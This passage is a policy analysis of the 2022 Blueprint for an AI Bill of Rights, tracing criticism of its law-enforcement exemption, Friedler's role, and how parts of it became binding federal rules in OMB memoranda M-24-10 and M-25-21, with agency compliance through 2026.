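Greco's example also leads to the most serious objection to the text, which concerns a legal notice on its second page, before the foreword. The notice states that the principles do not "prohibit or limit any lawful activity of a government agency" and specifically mentions "law enforcement, national security, or intelligence activities".

OSTP also wrote in the notice that, in law enforcement, telling people about a system "may not be appropriate, or may need to be adjusted" to protect sources and methods. It said national security and defense need "alternative, compatible safeguards" through existing policies, such as the Defense Department's principles for AI.

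Harlan Yu, who runs the technology and justice nonprofit Upturn, told the Brookings audience that he was "extremely troubled" by the notice because it seemed to exclude the areas where people most needed the protections. He attributed the notice to politics, saying that a document of this kind could not have come out without such a disclaimer. He still considered the Blueprint "a major step forward".

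Greco called the exemption the most disappointing part. He doubted that police and intelligence agencies would have followed the principles anyway, but thought an explicit exemption "emboldens them". He pointed out that several amendments in the original Bill of Rights exist to restrain this kind of power.

ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union made the same demand when the Blueprint came out, telling The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the government must enforce these rights in policing and national security too. The Brookings Institution's *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, a follow-up to the December event, also listed the explicit inclusion of law enforcement among the panelists' recommendations.

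The notice is not quite a blanket exemption. It leaves existing law and oversight in place. The Blueprint has no legal force, so it could not have restricted the police even without that sentence. OSTP lists predictive policing, license plate readers and real-time facial recognition among the systems the principles should cover. For settings such as criminal justice, the technical companion calls for "fully transparent models", whose behavior experts can explain in advance.

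The Blueprint is non-binding, so it works by changing what people expect, and OSTP gave police agencies an excuse for doing less. The passage about withholding notice is especially damaging because a defendant who doesn't know that facial recognition led to the arrest cannot ask whether the match was wrong.

Yu's explanation is plausible, given how many agencies had to be comfortable with the text, but he was speaking as an outsider. Venkatasubramanian, one of the drafters, did not discuss the notice with Hendrix, but he knew how large the gap was. He said that the use of AI in law enforcement raised many known concerns, had very little governance and was "still work in progress".

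The Brookings transcript records no answer from Friedler, but nobody asked her about the notice directly. After Yu first raised it, the chair, Nicol Turner Lee, asked Friedler for a general reaction, and she talked about putting the White House's weight behind civil rights. After Greco's criticism, Turner Lee asked Friedler about data privacy. Friedler was still a White House official and could hardly have disowned her office's legal text in public, so her silence is weak evidence of what she thought of it.

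## From a non-binding document to rules for federal agencies

Critics complained within days that nobody had to follow the Blueprint. Experts told Gizmodo that it lacked meaningful enforcement mechanisms. According to VentureBeat's *3 things the AI Bill of Rights does*, some people called it "toothless" against the harms that big technology companies cause.

Alex Engler, who liked the document, thought OSTP was partly to blame for this because of its "large flashy announcement". He told Hendrix that the title was probably "a communications error" for a long piece of non-binding advice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian said only that the staff "may have had one or two discussions" about the title.

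He defended publishing non-binding advice. OSTP can't make law, and he said that if its staff had waited for a law, "this might never have happened". He wanted state legislators, agencies and advocates to start using parts of the Blueprint before Congress acted.

Engler made a related defense in Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, writing that OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth" and that real enforcement would have to come from federal agencies. But his article also gives a good reason to doubt that they would act. In December 2020 OMB had asked agencies to document how their regulatory powers applied to AI. Only the Department of Health and Human Services gave a meaningful answer, and the departments of Education, Labor and Justice were among those that did not respond. OMB reviews agencies' budgets, so if they could ignore its request,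 they could ignore OSTP too.

### Friedler's answer

At Brookings in December 2022, Friedler pointed to the White House's influence and to agencies' existing powers. She said agencies were already using those powers to protect workers, make lenders more accountable and stop health care algorithms from discriminating. Harlan Yu agreed that many agencies had the powers they needed, but said they had been slow to apply them to new technology. He said only a few of the racial equity plans that agencies had published earlier that year dealt with technology at all.

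Friedler also wanted attention on industry. She said companies could gain a competitive advantage by making AI that people trust, and that some had already changed their practices to match their published principles. The Brookings Institution's follow-up was more skeptical, because companies generally profit from AI's opacity. The competitive argument is also weak for hiring or tenant-screening software, since the people it rejects are not the customers.

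A Senate staffer in the audience asked how to give the Blueprint "some teeth in Congress". The reply was that the country would need "essentially all of" the various bills on transparency, data privacy and harms in particular sectors. The transcript attributes this reply to the chair, Nicol Turner Lee, while Government Technology's *The AI Bill of Rights Is 'Mile One of a Long Marathon'* attributes part of it to Yu. The speaker was probably Friedler, because the question was about the White House's partners in Congress, the speaker mentioned the president's support for privacy legislation but declined to endorse a specific bill, and Turner Lee then thanked the speaker.

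Friedler's CV lists at least nine other talks during her time in office, with their titles and hosts but not their content. She presented the Blueprint at a Pennsylvania State University symposium nine days after its release, and also to a working group on AI at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Earlier in 2022, she gave an Atlantic Council webinar on human-centered uses of AI. She also spoke to researchers funded by the National Science Foundation about making work on fairness more useful for policy. At least two of the talks were about teaching ethics in computing courses, a subject of her academic work.

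### Two promises and a wider check

OSTP released the Blueprint alongside the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), which lists agency actions. Two of the promised actions are easy to check.

The Department of Education promised recommendations on AI by early 2023, as Tech Policy Press' *October 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2022) noted. It published them in May 2023. The Department of Housing and Urban Development promised guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening tools and issued it in spring 2024.

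An agency may have already planned the work it promised, so keeping the promise doesn't show that the Blueprint caused the work. In *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024), Lage, Pruitt and Arnold looked for the Blueprint's influence in the public records of all 15 federal departments, starting a year after its release. Twelve departments had done something in line with at least one of the five protections, but only five departments had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Much of the work had begun earlier or had another obvious cause. The Treasury, for example, appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 to comply with an executive order that President Trump had signed two years before.

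Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's effect on departments seemed "limited to non-existent". They could easily have missed some influence, since they did not interview anyone and officials who follow non-binding advice have no reason to cite it. They also left out independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Still, theirs is the best outside assessment of the Blueprint's first year, and it supports the critics.

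### From advice to instructions

Pressure for stronger measures grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the Center for American Progress, which had co-hosted one of OSTP's panels, called for an executive order to enforce the Blueprint, according to Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023).

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on October 30, 2023. It required OMB to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, OMB was to draw these practices from the Blueprint and from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

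OMB published a draft two days later and the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. Agencies had until December 1 to adopt the practices or stop using the affected systems, though they could seek extensions and waivers.

In *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability* (2023), a commentary on Biden's order and the draft OMB memorandum, Friedler, Haven and Chen warned that the next president could undo executive actions. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told OMB to revise the memorandum. OMB released the replacement, M-25-21, on April 3, 2025.

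### Friedler's part in the first memorandum

According to the author note in Friedler and Selbst's law article, Friedler "contributed to the Biden AI Memo" as part of her service at OSTP. But she left OSTP eleven months before the draft memo appeared, and her CV lists no post at OMB.

Friedler most likely worked on an early version of the OMB draft. Congress had ordered OMB to write guidance on federal AI in the AI in Government Act of 2020, so officials had reason to start long before Biden's order. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB could hardly have written a 26-page draft in two days. They do not say when the work began or what she did, and no other published account explains it.

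Friedler was a senior policy fellow at Data & Society from June to December 2023. While there, she co-wrote a public comment on the draft, *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum* (Friedler and Chen, 2023), urging OMB to keep the rule that agencies must stop using systems that fall short. OMB kept the rule, but because it was already in the draft, it's impossible to tell whether the comment made a difference.

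### One system under three documents

Suppose a federal agency uses software to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. The Blueprint covers this software because it could meaningfully affect access to government benefits. Both OMB memoranda use a narrower test, under which the software's output must be a "principal basis" for a decision or action. They also presume that systems for assessing requests for federal services are covered, but an agency might argue that a flag that only sends a claim to a human investigator is not a principal basis for stopping a payment.

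If the software is covered, the agency's main duties are as follows.

| Duty | Blueprint (2022) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in realistic conditions before use | Expected | Required | Required |
| Monitor during use | Expected | Required | Required |
| Reduce disparities between groups | Expected | Required, including some lawful disparities | "Appropriate mitigations", with the focus on unlawful discrimination |
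| Tell people when the system counts against them | Expected | Required | Dropped |
| Let people opt out | Where appropriate | Required in general, but not for systems used only against fraud | Dropped |
| Offer human review of a decision | Expected | Required where practicable | Required |

OMB's main addition was to require an agency that does not follow the practices to stop using the software unless it has a waiver. Each agency must also appoint a Chief AI Officer to oversee compliance. It must list its uses of AI in a public inventory, as Trump's 2020 order first required.

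OMB left most of the Blueprint's data privacy protection out of M-24-10 because it deferred to existing rules on most privacy questions. Friedler and Selbst explain that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient. A separate office within OMB also handles privacy.

Suppose the software wrongly flags 60 of every 1,000 honest claims from Black people and 20 of every 1,000 from white people. M-24-10 required the agency to reduce such a disparity if it decreased equity, whether or not a court would call it illegal. M-25-21 has no such requirement. Later in April 2025, Trump ordered the government to stop treating disparate impact as a valid theory of discrimination, so an agency might consider the disparity lawful. Friedler and Selbst say that Trump's position misstates the law.

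Dropping notice also weakens the duty to offer human review, which OMB kept. A claimant whose payments stop may not learn that software flagged the claim, just as a defendant may never hear of a facial recognition match. She can still ask for a human review, but she has no reason to question the software. Friedler and Selbst use wrongful fraud findings as their example of this danger.

### What the two administrations agree on

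Those two changes, on equity and notice, are the points of disagreement in Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*. They argue that the memoranda agree on more:

- OMB should identify the kinds of AI that matter most, instead of leaving each agency to decide.
- Agencies need officials who are responsible for AI and a council to coordinate their work.
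- Agencies must not use high-impact AI until protections are in place.
- The protections should include specific practices such as testing, impact assessments and human review.
- The public should be able to see how the government uses AI.

Their law article gives a reason for this continuity. The government uses AI for tasks as different as spotting invasive bullfrogs and predicting veterans' risk of suicide. A principle such as "be fair" is too vague for an agency to carry out, but OMB could never write separate rules for every use. OMB therefore needs what they call an "intermediate instrument", specific enough for it to check and general enough for every agency. Canada solved the same problem with a questionnaire that produces a risk score. The higher the score, the more safeguards a department must adopt.

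The argument is convincing about why OMB needed some memorandum, but less convincing about why it kept so much of M-24-10. Friedler and Selbst acknowledge two simpler reasons in a footnote: some of Trump's technology officials had worked on AI in earlier administrations, and starting again would have taken a lot of work. The Trump administration emphasized the differences, saying M-25-21 reduced "onerous rules". The new memorandum is about a third shorter than M-24-10, and it is often unclear whether OMB cut a passage to change the policy or just to save words.

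### How much came from the Blueprint

Friedler and Selbst say the Blueprint "fed directly into" M-24-10. Friedler is judging her own work, and Selbst had written with her before, but readers can check their main evidence by comparing the two documents. Both group the effects that matter under civil rights, equal opportunities and access to services, with many of the same examples. Their passages on testing share whole phrases. For example, both say test conditions should "mirror as closely as possible" those of actual use. Biden's order also named the Blueprint as a source.

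In its framework, NIST let organizations decide how much risk to tolerate, so one with a high tolerance could follow the framework and do very little. OMB instead told agencies which harms they had to manage, as OSTP had done in the Blueprint.

This evidence shows where much of the wording and approach came from, but agencies might have had binding rules even without the Blueprint. Trump's December 2020 order, Executive Order 13960, had already set nine principles for federal AI, including that systems should be accurate, regularly monitored and accountable. In 2020 Congress had also told OMB to write guidance, and it repeated the demand in 2022. OMB would therefore have had to produce some guidance anyway, though probably with less about civil rights.

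Those other origins also help explain what survived. In M-25-21, OMB cites the 2020 order and both acts of Congress in support of its requirements. The 2020 order doesn't mention equity, and the duties OMB dropped include reducing lawful disparities and notifying individuals, both prominent in the Blueprint. The Blueprint kept some influence in 2025, since much of the testing and human review remains, but these parts are also the easiest to justify without it.

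The finding by Lage and colleagues is compatible with this influence because they studied the year before M-24-10, when the Blueprint was only advice. The Blueprint seems to have had little effect on agencies until OMB turned parts of it into instructions.

### Compliance up to 2026

Agencies' first reports under M-24-10, due after the 2024 election, varied widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 229 uses of AI, 145 of which could affect rights or safety. It had extensions for almost all of those, but Friedler and Selbst found its completed assessments thoughtful. The department acknowledged that a model for predicting suicide risk was performing worse over time and that clinicians might rely on it too much.

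The Justice Department listed 240 uses, including 140 that could affect rights or safety, and took no extensions. It gave the key risks as "None" for every system already in use that it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector known to produce false alerts. The department met its deadline, but these answers don't show that anyone had examined the risks.

M-25-21 set a new deadline of April 3, 2026 for agencies. FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, asked 28 agencies whether they had met it. Some had, others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed it entirely. OMB does not appear to have replaced M-25-21, and Trump's 2020 order remains in place.

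Some agencies told FedScoop that they had reclassified systems. Reclassifying a system may be correct if it turns out not to be the main basis for any important decision, but it also frees the agency from all the minimum practices. Agencies must publicly disclose any waivers for high-impact systems, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, but a system no longer classed as high-impact doesn't need a waiver.
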